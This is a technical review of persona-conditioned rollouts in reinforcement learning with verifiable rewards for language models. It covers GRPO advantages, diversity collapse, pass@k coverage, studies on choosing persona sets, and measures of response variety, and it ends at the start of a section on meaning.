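# Persona-conditioned rollouts in reinforcement learning for language models

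## Background: rollouts, rewards and the loss of variety in training

Persona-conditioned rollouts are a way to vary a language model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete attempt, which is then scored. A persona condition is text in the prompt that gives the model a role, a style or a belief for that one rollout. For example, the prompt might ask for the answer of a cautious auditor, or of someone convinced that the obvious approach is wrong. Many of the best-controlled experiments instead use a strategy instruction, which tells the model how to approach the task (look for a symmetry, work backwards) without giving it an identity. Their results are only indirect evidence about personas. After training, people normally use the model with only the task in its prompt. The model prompted this way is the plain policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy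 is whatever chooses the actions, which here are the successive pieces of text.

### How scores become an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a known one, and for a coding problem, it runs tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. At each training step, the model produces a group of rollouts for a task, often 8 or 16. The program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The adjusted model then produces the next group.

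A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each rollout against the others for the same task. Its measure is the advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R is the rollout's reward. Take a group of eight with three correct answers. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one.

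When all eight attempts in a group fail, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves every advantage at zero, so the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is a serious problem for hard tasks. If a model solves a task one time in twenty, all eight attempts will fail in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). If it solves the task one time in a hundred, they will all fail in about 92%. Algorithms that give each failure a fixed negative reward do get a signal from an all-failed group, but it only makes the failed attempts less likely, because the group contains no successful attempt to reinforce.

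### One attempt and many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems that the model solves at least once when it has many attempts, and researchers read it from pass@k at a large k, such as 256.

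Two models can rank in opposite orders on pass@1 and pass@256. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%. A model with a 50% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@256 of 50%. RLVR appears to move models some way from the first profile towards the second.

### The narrowing

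In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training tasks rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

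Much of the loss of variety happens late in training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their explanation follows from the formula above. One success in eight attempts suggests that p is about 1/8, which already makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem therefore cannot add coverage, but they can still concentrate the model's outputs.

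The size of the loss varies widely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that coverage on the AIME, an American competition exam, was roughly unchanged after training. Cai and colleagues found an average change in pass@256 of only −0.5 points across five models and three benchmarks, but there were large gains in some cases and large losses in others.

| Study | Model and benchmark | pass@1, before → after (%) | pass@256, before → after (%) |
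|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 9.2 → 12.4 | 73.6 → 55.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 12.2 → 36.7 |

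The starting pass@1 of zero in the last row is suspiciously low for that model. Some of the rise may come from the model now finishing its answers, or formatting them in a way the checker accepts.

Coverage can also stay level while the responses become less varied. In the Qwen3-4B comparison, 16 responses to a problem had on average 15.6 distinct openings before training and 3.2 after it. Pass@k also doesn't show whether a model's correct answers are all the same. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of tasks with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph, with a checker that identifies which solution the model reached as well as whether it is correct. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms in five domains, and the variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons.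 In the Python domain, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the algorithm.

The same team tested seven leading commercial and open models. Each model's correct answers were about as varied as if it had fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its attempts at the harder graph problems right, but it produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings per eight attempts at the same problem. These results show that the models' outputs are narrow, but the cause can't be determined without earlier versions of the models to compare.

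The cause of this diversity collapse is fairly well understood for RLVR itself. Every correct answer earns the same reward, but a solution that the model already favors appears in more rollouts, so it is reinforced more often and becomes still more frequent. A rare solution drops out of the groups, and its expected contribution to the update shrinks towards zero. *The Road Less Traveled* (Kang and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates an extreme case with a toy task in which any of 20 hidden place names earned the reward. Once a rollout hit one of the names, the model converged on it. Every group was then uniformly correct, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped before the model found the other 19 names.

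The loss of variety also spreads from solved tasks to unsolved ones. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted distinct answers to unsolved training problems and found that the trained model gave fewer than the base model did for the same number of samples. A task the model has never solved produces no reward-driven update, but the same parameters serve every task, so the narrowing learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones, where new ideas are most needed.

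### Does training add ability or only sharpen it?

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no new ones. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The trained model's responses were also highly probable under the base model, although this was tested on only two problems. Of 25 very hard grade-school problems that a base model got right at least once, 24 had at least one response with valid reasoning, so lucky guessing does not explain the base models' results. By contrast, distillation, meaning training on the outputs of a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve.

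Later work on standard mathematics mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the base model could already solve all 29 of the grade-school problems that training had apparently fixed, within 64 samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most gains to finishing within the length limit and to greater reliability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) nearly matched GRPO on single attempts without further training, by sampling the base model in a way that favors responses to which it already assigns high probability. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the method on AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain over always taking the most probable next token.

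Some of the evidence on the other side comes from tracking individual problems instead of averages. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so total coverage fell. When they restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Cai and colleagues repeatedly located the limit of what a model could solve, supplied a few worked solutions from a teacher model at that limit, and then ran GRPO. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, and 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable. Because the method used a teacher model, these gains cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

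Constructed tasks give clearer cases of a model learning to solve problems it rarely or never solved before training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model reached solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles on which a model scored 0% at pass@128 before training in stages and 100% afterwards. One possible explanation, given in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that training makes simple steps reliable enough for the model to chain them into solutions it could not previously complete.

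These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports gains in pass@128 only where pre-training had left room for improvement and the training tasks were at the edge of the model's competence. Competition mathematics is heavily represented in pre-training data, and sharpening seems to describe ordinary RLVR better there. This matters for personas because changing the prompt supplies no worked solutions. A persona can help only where the model already has a useful approach that it rarely takes under the plain prompt.

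### Why not raise the temperature?

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) argue that individual tokens (words or parts of words) are the wrong level at which to explore. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the obvious way to make repetitive rollouts more varied is to raise the sampling temperature, so that the model more often picks something other than the likeliest token. A robot arm that moves slightly at random still makes a usable movement, but random tokens usually turn a proof into nonsense. When the proof still makes sense, it often expresses the same idea in different words.

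Kang and Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3.1 for a Chinese place name 500 times at temperature 1, a common setting in training, and got 11 distinct names. When they had the model list ten names per request at the same temperature, so that each new name followed the earlier ones in the text, the 500 names included 80 distinct ones.

Turning the temperature up has had mixed results:

- Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.
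- Zhang and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and could not close the coverage gap they had found.
- For GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that going from 0 to 2 raised pass@8 from 65.6% to 79.4%, while accuracy per response fell from 62.1% to 55.9%.
- For another model, Kimi K3, going from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, largely because most responses ran on until they hit the length limit.

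Those tests all concern finished models, and there is less evidence about temperature during training. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained role-playing models in *MOA*, mention that a higher temperature barely changed the reward curve and added little variety.

### Variety in training and variety in the finished model

Song and colleagues distinguish two goals that are often both called "more diversity", and a training method can pursue both. The first, which they call historical exploration, is to try many different answers over the course of training. This helps the model find solutions and so tends to raise pass@1, but the trained model may still give the same answer every time. The second, which they call batch exploration, is to have the model produce varied outputs when people use it. This raises pass@k but does not by itself widen the search during training.

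Personas can be used to find solutions during training or to keep the finished model's outputs varied. When they are used only to find solutions, they succeed if the model becomes more accurate under the plain prompt, which has no persona, however uniform its outputs are. If users will make several attempts and keep the best, the finished model has to stay varied, either under the plain prompt or with personas still in the prompt.

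### Conditioning as a mixture

Giving each rollout its own condition turns the training policy into a mixture:

π_mix(y | x) = Σ p(c) π(y | x, c)

Here x is the task, y is a response, c is a condition and p(c) is the share of rollouts that receive it. The sum runs over all conditions, including the plain prompt. Every component uses the same model parameters. Dilkes and colleagues write their training policy in this form, with strategy instructions as the conditions. They describe the mixture's possible responses as the union of what its components can produce. However, a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some tiny probability, so a condition can only change whether a good response is likely enough to appear in a group of eight.

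On any one task, the mixture's chance of success is the weighted average of its components' chances. Suppose the plain prompt succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Four conditions are added, one of which succeeds 10% of the time, while the other three do no better than the plain prompt. If all five get equal shares, the average is about 2.1%, and a group of eight attempts contains a success about 15% of the time, against 0.8% for the plain prompt. Mixing can also lower the success rate. If the plain prompt solves a task half the time and four distracting conditions each solve it 30% of the time, the average falls to 34%.

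The idea has a precedent in older reinforcement learning. Methods such as VIC and DIAYN, which Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, take as their starting point, feed an agent an arbitrary code z, called a skill, along with its observations. Training then maximizes the mutual information between the code and the agent's behavior τ:

I(τ; z | x) = H(τ | x) − H(τ | x, z)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The objective is large when behavior varies widely overall but is predictable once the code is known, so each code comes to stand for a distinct, repeatable way of acting. *UpSkill* applies this to language models with numbered codes. These codes have no meaning before training, whereas a persona or strategy described in plain words does, because the model has read a great deal of text by and about auditors, skeptics and geometers. But the mixture formula has no term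 that rewards different behavior under different conditions. If the model solves a problem the same way in every role, the mixture is no broader than the plain policy.

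## Choosing and writing the personas

The variety that personas add depends largely on the persona descriptions in the prompt. Their writer must decide what to vary, how many personas to use, how much detail to give, and whether to use the same set for every task.

### What to vary

One example problem is to count the ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 10 so that no two are consecutive. One method starts from all 120 possible choices and subtracts those with a consecutive pair. Multiplying the 9 such pairs by the 8 options for the remaining number gives 72, which counts each of the 8 runs of three, such as 4, 5, 6, twice. The correct number to subtract is therefore 64, which leaves 56. A shorter method subtracts 1 from the middle number and 2 from the largest. Every allowed choice then becomes an unrestricted choice of three numbers from 1 to 8, and there are 56 of those.

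Four kinds of added text could affect the solution in different ways. The last column of the table is informed guesswork, not experimental results.

| What varies | Example of the added text | What it can plausibly change |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are an auditor who checks other people's calculations." | The amount of checking. The model may try its formula on a smaller case and notice the double counting. |
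| Style | "Write short numbered steps with one equation in each." | Mainly the presentation. Explicit steps may prevent a slip, but the method will probably stay the same. |
| Belief | "You believe that the method most people try first on this problem gives a wrong answer." | Readiness to drop the subtraction method. If the belief is false, the model may throw away a correct result. |
| Strategy | "Look for a one-to-one match with a counting problem that has no restriction." | The method itself. This text points to the shorter solution but would be useless for many other problems. |

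Strategy instructions have the most predictable effect because they specify an action. A role's effect depends on what the model associates with it, and many roles have no obvious connection to combinatorics.

Training studies have used several of these kinds. Dilkes and colleagues use strategy instructions, and *UpSkill* uses numbered codes. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses roles with conflicting views to train a model called MultiRole-R1. None of the three studies assigns beliefs to rollouts as a separate condition. MultiRole-R1 comes closest, since a role chosen for its opposing opinion includes a belief, but the design does not separate the effect of the belief from that of the role.

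A persona can also describe traits of the human user instead of the model, as in *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Variety then comes from the model adapting its answer to different people. This makes sense for advice or ideas, but it's less clear why the user's traits should change the proof of a theorem.

### How many, how detailed, and for which tasks

The sets in these studies are small. Dilkes and colleagues chose five instructions, Moon and colleagues five personas, and Wang and colleagues three roles. Wang and colleagues settled on three after a pilot in which a model considered opinion questions from several roles in turn. The number of distinct opinions kept rising as they added roles, but more slowly after the third. Moon and colleagues estimated that their pool of 997 personas was about as varied as 10 completely different ones, but they picked five for convenience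 and so that people could sort the responses by hand.

More conditions also mean fewer attempts under each. Suppose only one condition in the set ever works, and it succeeds 10% of the time. A group of eight rollouts will then contain a success 19% of the time with four conditions, which get two attempts each, and 10% of the time with eight, which get one. Extra conditions are worth having only if they raise the chance that the set includes one that works by enough to offset this loss.

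The amount of detail varies much more. Dilkes and colleagues use single-sentence instructions. The personas that Moon and colleagues generate can be nearly 600 words long and must cover age, education, occupation, tastes and manner of speaking to a chatbot, among other things. Neither study compared short and long versions of the same condition. A long biography gives the model more to draw on, but most of it is probably irrelevant to a mathematics problem.

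A fixed set of conditions takes few resources to produce, and researchers can inspect it in advance, but some of the conditions will not suit a given problem. Wang and colleagues instead have the model propose roles for each question. Dilkes and colleagues describe concurrent work by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which a stronger model writes strategies for each problem. These strategies are more relevant, but the stronger model may also supply part of the solution, in which case any gain comes from outside help as well as variety.

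### Building a varied set: *Breaking Homogeneity*

Moon and colleagues (September 2026) choose personas as a set, because five personas that are each interesting may still resemble one another. They did not train the model that answers, Gemma-4-31B, so their experiments test prompting and are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

A text encoder turns each persona into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar texts usually lie close together. The main experiments use Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the original pool already varies a lot. The paper then compares two goals for a set S of five personas:

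- Coverage makes the set representative. It looks for the smallest radius r at which 90% of the pool lies within r of some chosen persona.
- Dispersion makes the set spread out. It maximizes the distance between the two closest members, min d(p, q) over all pairs p, q in S.

Selecting for coverage means choosing personas so that almost every other persona in the pool is close to at least one of them. Selecting for dispersion means choosing personas that are far from each other, which mostly come from the edges of the pool. The two goals conflict in practice. At the radius where a coverage set represented 90% of the pool, the dispersion set represented 0.5%.

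Either goal can guide how to select personas from the existing pool or generate new ones. For coverage, the generator divides the embedding space into 1,024 equal-sized regions and samples personas so that each region it can reach eventually gets equal probability. This raised the share of occupied regions from 62% to 97%.

For dispersion, the generator is an evolutionary search:

1. It draws five personas at random and keeps as parents the one farthest from its nearest neighbor and the one in the emptiest area. It repeats this until the parents amount to 5% of the population.
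2. A language model criticizes each parent, suggesting unusual traits that would set it apart, and then rewrites it accordingly.
3. The new persona joins the population if it passes checks on length, language and completeness and also either clearly improves on its parent in both isolation and emptiness or ranks in the top quarter of the population on both.
4. When two new personas from the same round are nearly identical, the search keeps the more isolated one.

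The search expanded the pool from 997 personas to 1,869, and the dispersion rule then chose the final five. The search produced, for example, a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who arranges flowers competitively and plans the garden on topographic charts. The two closest personas in the final set were 24.4 apart, compared with 21.0 for dispersion selection from the original pool and 13.7 for random personas.

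The paper proves that its two selection methods find the best possible sets, and that the region-based generator approaches its target. The evolutionary search has no such guarantee. All the proofs concern distances between personas, not between responses, so experiments are needed to find out whether the responses also differ.

### What the personas did to the responses

The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a tin can. Moon and colleagues collected 25 uses per condition for each of seven objects. In the table, "spread" is the volume that the embedded responses enclose. Another language model rated usefulness.

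| Condition | Spread of uses | Distinct categories per valid use | Usefulness (1–5) | Valid uses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 0.29 | 4.30 | 98.4 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.33 | 4.28 | 99.3 |
| Dispersion selection | 1.96 | 0.36 | 4.23 | 98.6 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.43 | 4.08 | 98.5 |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.56 | 3.59 | 93.0 |
| Gibberish personas | 3.14 | 0.38 | 4.02 | 69.3 |
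| Creativity prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 0.50 | 3.38 | 96.8 |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.58 | 3.38 | 97.9 |

Evolved personas increased the spread by nearly 80% over the task alone and raised the judge's creativity score from 2.72 to 3.10. Random personas raised the score to 2.96, so much of that gain came from having personas at all. Selecting personas for coverage under the main distance measure gave a spread of 1.50, no better than choosing them at random. The reported error margins come from repeated runs with the chosen personas, so they don't measure how much the results of a second evolutionary search would differ.

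The creativity prompt, which defines what a creative use is and gives the model no persona, produced twice the spread of the evolved personas, but its uses were less practical. Adding evolved personas to the prompt widened the spread of uses further without reducing their usefulness. If the aim is only to get unusual answers, asking for them directly may work better than writing an elaborate set of biographies.

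The gibberish personas control for the length of the added text. Moon and colleagues took ordinary personas and replaced the content words with invented ones, keeping the length about the same. The model tended to copy the invented words into its answers, which would have inflated the distance between them, so the researchers deleted those words before measuring the spread. Even so, gibberish produced a larger spread than the evolved personas. But almost a third of the uses proposed with gibberish personas were invalid, and on the three objects for which human answers exist, their creativity score was 2.37, below the 2.78 for the task alone. A spread measured on embeddings can therefore rise because answers are incoherent, and researchers who omit either a nonsense control or a validity check could mistake this for variety.

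Moon and colleagues used five requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests to chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each, ten per persona. The average similarity between responses fell from 0.946 with the task alone to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolved ones. Responses also differed more between evolved personas than within the same one, and this gap was almost twice as large as the gap for random personas. This suggests that the variety came from the personas and not just from random sampling.

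Personas lowered judged quality from 4.84 out of 5 for the task alone to 4.43 with random personas and 3.48 with evolved ones. The quality judge agreed only weakly with human raters (a rank correlation of 0.16), so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The main text describes the personas as keeping the model on task because 99.2% of responses were valid, but validity is a much weaker standard than quality. With gibberish, only 12% of responses were valid.

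A prompt called Diverse Multi-Agent Debate (DMAD), which has the model combine different reasoning methods, largely avoided the loss of quality. Adding evolved personas to it gave a quality score of 4.86 but a similarity of 0.900, so most of the extra variety was lost too.

On the Divergent Association Task, personas made no clear difference to the main score. The task is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid ones. The model scored 89.1 without a persona, 89.2 with random personas, 89.5 with evolved ones and 89.2 with gibberish. The main text presents these small differences as a steady improvement, but according to a note in the appendix, scores this close can't be interpreted as a ranking. The model was already ahead of about 96% of the human lists, which left little room to improve. Personas did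 make it repeat itself less from one list to the next. The ten most common words made up 53% of all words without a persona and 45% with evolved ones.

Greater distance between personas may lead to greater distance between responses. Across 14 ways of building a persona set, the correlation between the two distances was 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task (90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on Infinity-Chat. When Moon and colleagues changed only the goal, from coverage to dispersion, responses spread out more in all 12 comparisons.

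The personas written for each task, using a method by Jin and colleagues (2025), are a strong exception. Their texts are very similar. The smallest cosine distance within a set was 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random personas and 0.39 for evolved ones. Yet they produced more varied uses than either, probably because they all mention the same subject, which makes the texts similar, but each suggests a different approach to it. Writing personas for each task isn't always better, since on Infinity-Chat they produced less variety than the evolved personas. Distances between persona texts are at best a rough first filter for choosing a set.

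### Choosing by what the model solves

Dilkes and colleagues chose their instructions by testing them on problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a sample of 250 training problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 retried the ones it got wrong. The team grouped the correct solutions into ten strategies and wrote three wordings of each. Qwen3-4B then attempted another 250 problems 16 times with each wording, making 120,000 attempts in all. The team first selected the strategy that solved the most problems, then repeatedly added the one that solved the most of the remaining problems, until they had five. The five strategies were working backwards, constructing an example that attains a bound, looking for symmetry, splitting the problem into independent parts, and restating it in another area of mathematics.

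The choice of strategies made very little difference. Of the 252 ways to pick five strategies from ten, the best solved 235 of the 250 problems and the worst solved 227. Any sensible set may be good enough, or the test may have been too easy to tell the sets apart. Each set got 240 attempts at every problem (five strategies, three wordings, 16 attempts), and with that many, a model may solve nearly every problem it is capable of solving, whatever the prompt says.

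Comparing the instructions with the plain prompt is more informative. Dilkes and colleagues measured the models' pass@256 before training on 120 harder competition problems, with and without the instructions. The instructions raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 51.2% to 54.4%, or about four problems. They lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 55.8%, or nine problems, even though this was the model used to select them. Success on ordinary training problems was evidently a poor guide to success on harder ones. The method later improved the smaller model's accuracy in training but not the larger one's. This fits the comparison, but two models are too few to show that the comparison reliably predicts training results.

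This check needs no training and works equally well for personas. It should use problems near the limit of what the model can solve and the same number of attempts with and without the added text.

### Choosing roles that are relevant and opposed

MultiRole-R1 uses a rule that balances how well a role fits the question against how much it differs from the other candidates. Wang and colleagues first prompt the model for roles with conflicting viewpoints. They then set the probability of choosing role i as:

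P(i) = softmax(relevance of i + α × average of (1 − similarity of i and j))

The average is over the other roles j, and α sets the weight given to contrast. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. Similarity is the cosine between the model's embeddings of the two roles, given the question.

Suppose the question is whether a city should close its center to cars, and the candidates are a cyclist, a bicycle courier and a shopkeeper, with relevance scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7. The cyclist and the courier have a similarity of 0.9, and the shopkeeper has a similarity of 0.5 to each. With α = 0, the shopkeeper is the least likely choice, at 28%. With α = 2, the scores become 2.6, 2.5 and 2.7, and the shopkeeper is the most likely, at 37%.

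The rule compares roles in relation to the question, whereas the distances in *Breaking Homogeneity* do not depend on the task. Taking the question into account is an advantage, because two people with very different biographies may hold the same opinion about cars. But Wang and colleagues designed the rule for subjective questions, on which people legitimately disagree. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so opposed conclusions are of no use there. The personas would need to differ in their methods instead, and a similarity score based on roles may not capture that difference.

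### What a persona prompt costs

A persona changes how a model approaches a problem, but it also has side effects. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these using real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They made a copy of each opening request that removed only the role. Both versions included the same one to three demands that a program could check, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

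Strict instruction following, which requires an answer to meet every checkable demand, fell in all eight models. The drop ranged from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.9% to 58.0%) to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B (89.0% to 58.9%). Adjusting for length barely changed the effect, so longer answers don't explain it. Scores fell most for demands on the body of the text, including required words, length limits and closing phrases, and less for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues suggest that the tendency to explain like an expert interferes with meeting such demands, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

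The gains were in expert depth, meaning attention to priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. A language model scored this from 1 to 5 against a checklist. Six of the eight models improved clearly, by between 0.39 and 0.99 points. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gain, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none at all. The four Qwen models improved most, but adjusting for their longer answers removed more than half of the gain. The remaining 0.36 points were still statistically significant. Seven of the eight models also produced more complete plans, procedures and documents.

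Personas made unsupported details slightly more common in most of the models, largely because the answers were longer. The most common unsupported details in one model's failures were statistics without a source (33%) and names of people or institutions (25%).

In reinforcement learning, the loss of instruction following could matter more than the gain in depth. Programs that check answers usually require a set format and give no reward to an answer they can't parse. If a persona raised the chance of a correct solution from 20% to 25% but a quarter of those correct solutions missed the format, only 18.75% of attempts would be rewarded, and the persona would look worse than the plain prompt. Ji and colleagues did not test mathematical answer formats, so the real loss could be much smaller. Counting format failures separately for each persona would show whether a low score reflects bad reasoning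 or bad formatting.

### Do expert personas improve accuracy?

Telling a model that it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate. Ji and colleagues found that whether personas seemed to help or hurt factual correctness depended on which model judged the responses. On the same 200 pairs of responses, Qwen and Gemini models scored the responses with personas slightly higher for correctness, while GPT and Claude models scored them slightly lower.

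Their review of earlier work reports similar results. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that personas had small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice questions, and Basil and colleagues (2025) concluded that expert personas do not improve factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the task, and that personas hurt performance when the model has to recall facts.

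Wang and colleagues tested role-play prompting as one of the baselines for their method, using models they had not yet trained. The table gives accuracy with a standard step-by-step prompt, then with role-play.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (CSQA) | Opinions across countries (GlobalOpinionQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.5 → 85.7 | 63.1 → 55.1 | 32.6 → 41.7 |
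| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.9 → 77.3 | 67.2 → 67.3 | 38.4 → 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 85.6 → 91.5 | 75.9 → 75.7 | 36.8 → 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.4 → 93.6 | 80.8 → 73.0 | 42.1 → 47.6 |

Role-play helped every model on the opinion questions, where the correct answer depends on whose view the question asks for. It also raised the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 8 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It lowered two models' scores on common sense by about 8 points and left the other two unchanged. The mathematics result is encouraging, but GSM8K is easy for current models, so the result is little evidence that role-play would help on problems that a model almost never solves.

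A persona that does worse on average can still be useful for training if it sometimes solves problems on which the plain prompt fails, so average accuracy is the wrong standard for choosing personas. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Ji and colleagues, improve reasoning accuracy by generating one answer with a persona and one without, then selecting between them for each question. This would not work if personas helped or hurt equally on every question.

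## Testing whether the personas add real variety

Personas can make rollouts look different without changing how the model solves the problem. To find out whether a set of personas is worth using in training, researchers have to decide what counts as a difference, measure it, and compare the result with the same measurement on rollouts from the plain prompt.

### Four levels of variety

Two rollouts can differ in their wording, their meaning, their approach or the tasks they solve. The table's examples use the earlier problem of choosing three numbers from 1 to 10 with no two consecutive. One method subtracts 64 unwanted choices from 120, and the other shifts the numbers so that the restriction disappears.

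| Level | Example of a difference | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One rollout has "120 − 64 = 56" and another has "taking 64 from 120 leaves 56". | Repeated phrases, or how far the text compresses |
| Meaning | One rollout checks its formula on a smaller case and another doesn't. | Distance between embeddings |
| Approach | One rollout subtracts and another shifts the numbers. | People or a language model group the solutions by method |
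| Tasks solved | One persona leads to solutions of a problem on which another always fails. | Coverage, and the overlap between the sets of solved tasks |

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rollouts get different rewards only when their outcomes differ. Variety of approach matters because a different method may work where the usual one fails. Differences in wording and meaning are the easiest to measure, but two rollouts can differ in both and still make the same mistake.

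### Wording

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tests whether detailed personas vary a model's wording more than short ones do. It uses 100 creative-writing requests from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by people, and 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub, a large collection written by language models. The short version of each persona keeps only the first clause, so a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers becomes just a PR manager. Two models answer every request under every persona, first without a word limit and then with one based on the length of a human answer to the same request.

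The table gives the compression ratio, which is the size of the responses divided by their size after a compression program has removed repetition. A lower ratio means more varied wording. The human answers had a ratio of 2.51.

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
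| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Coarse personas did about as well as detailed ones. For Llama, the word limit alone lowered the ratio by 0.20, more than three times as much as the personas did. Longer responses tend to repeat themselves more, so a persona that only made responses shorter would seem to add variety. Other measures were less favorable to personas. With personas, Llama repeated long phrases across responses more often, and DeepSeek's responses became more uniform in length. A score for similarity of meaning did not improve for either model.

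Kambhatla and colleagues also compared the content of DeepSeek's responses to the same request under the detailed and coarse personas. With the word limit, the average cosine similarity was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical embeddings. That figure is hard to judge without the same measurement for pairs of responses written without a persona. Longer requests produced more similar responses (a rank correlation of 0.36), and the researchers conclude that a detailed request overrides the persona. If they are right, personas may change little on a competition problem, which specifies the task exactly, but the researchers tested only creative writing.

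The study is good evidence that long biographies add little to the variety of wording. It is weaker evidence about rollouts, because each score covers responses to 100 different requests, one per request, while a training group contains several responses to the same task. Personas could have a larger or smaller effect on variety within such a group.

### Meaning

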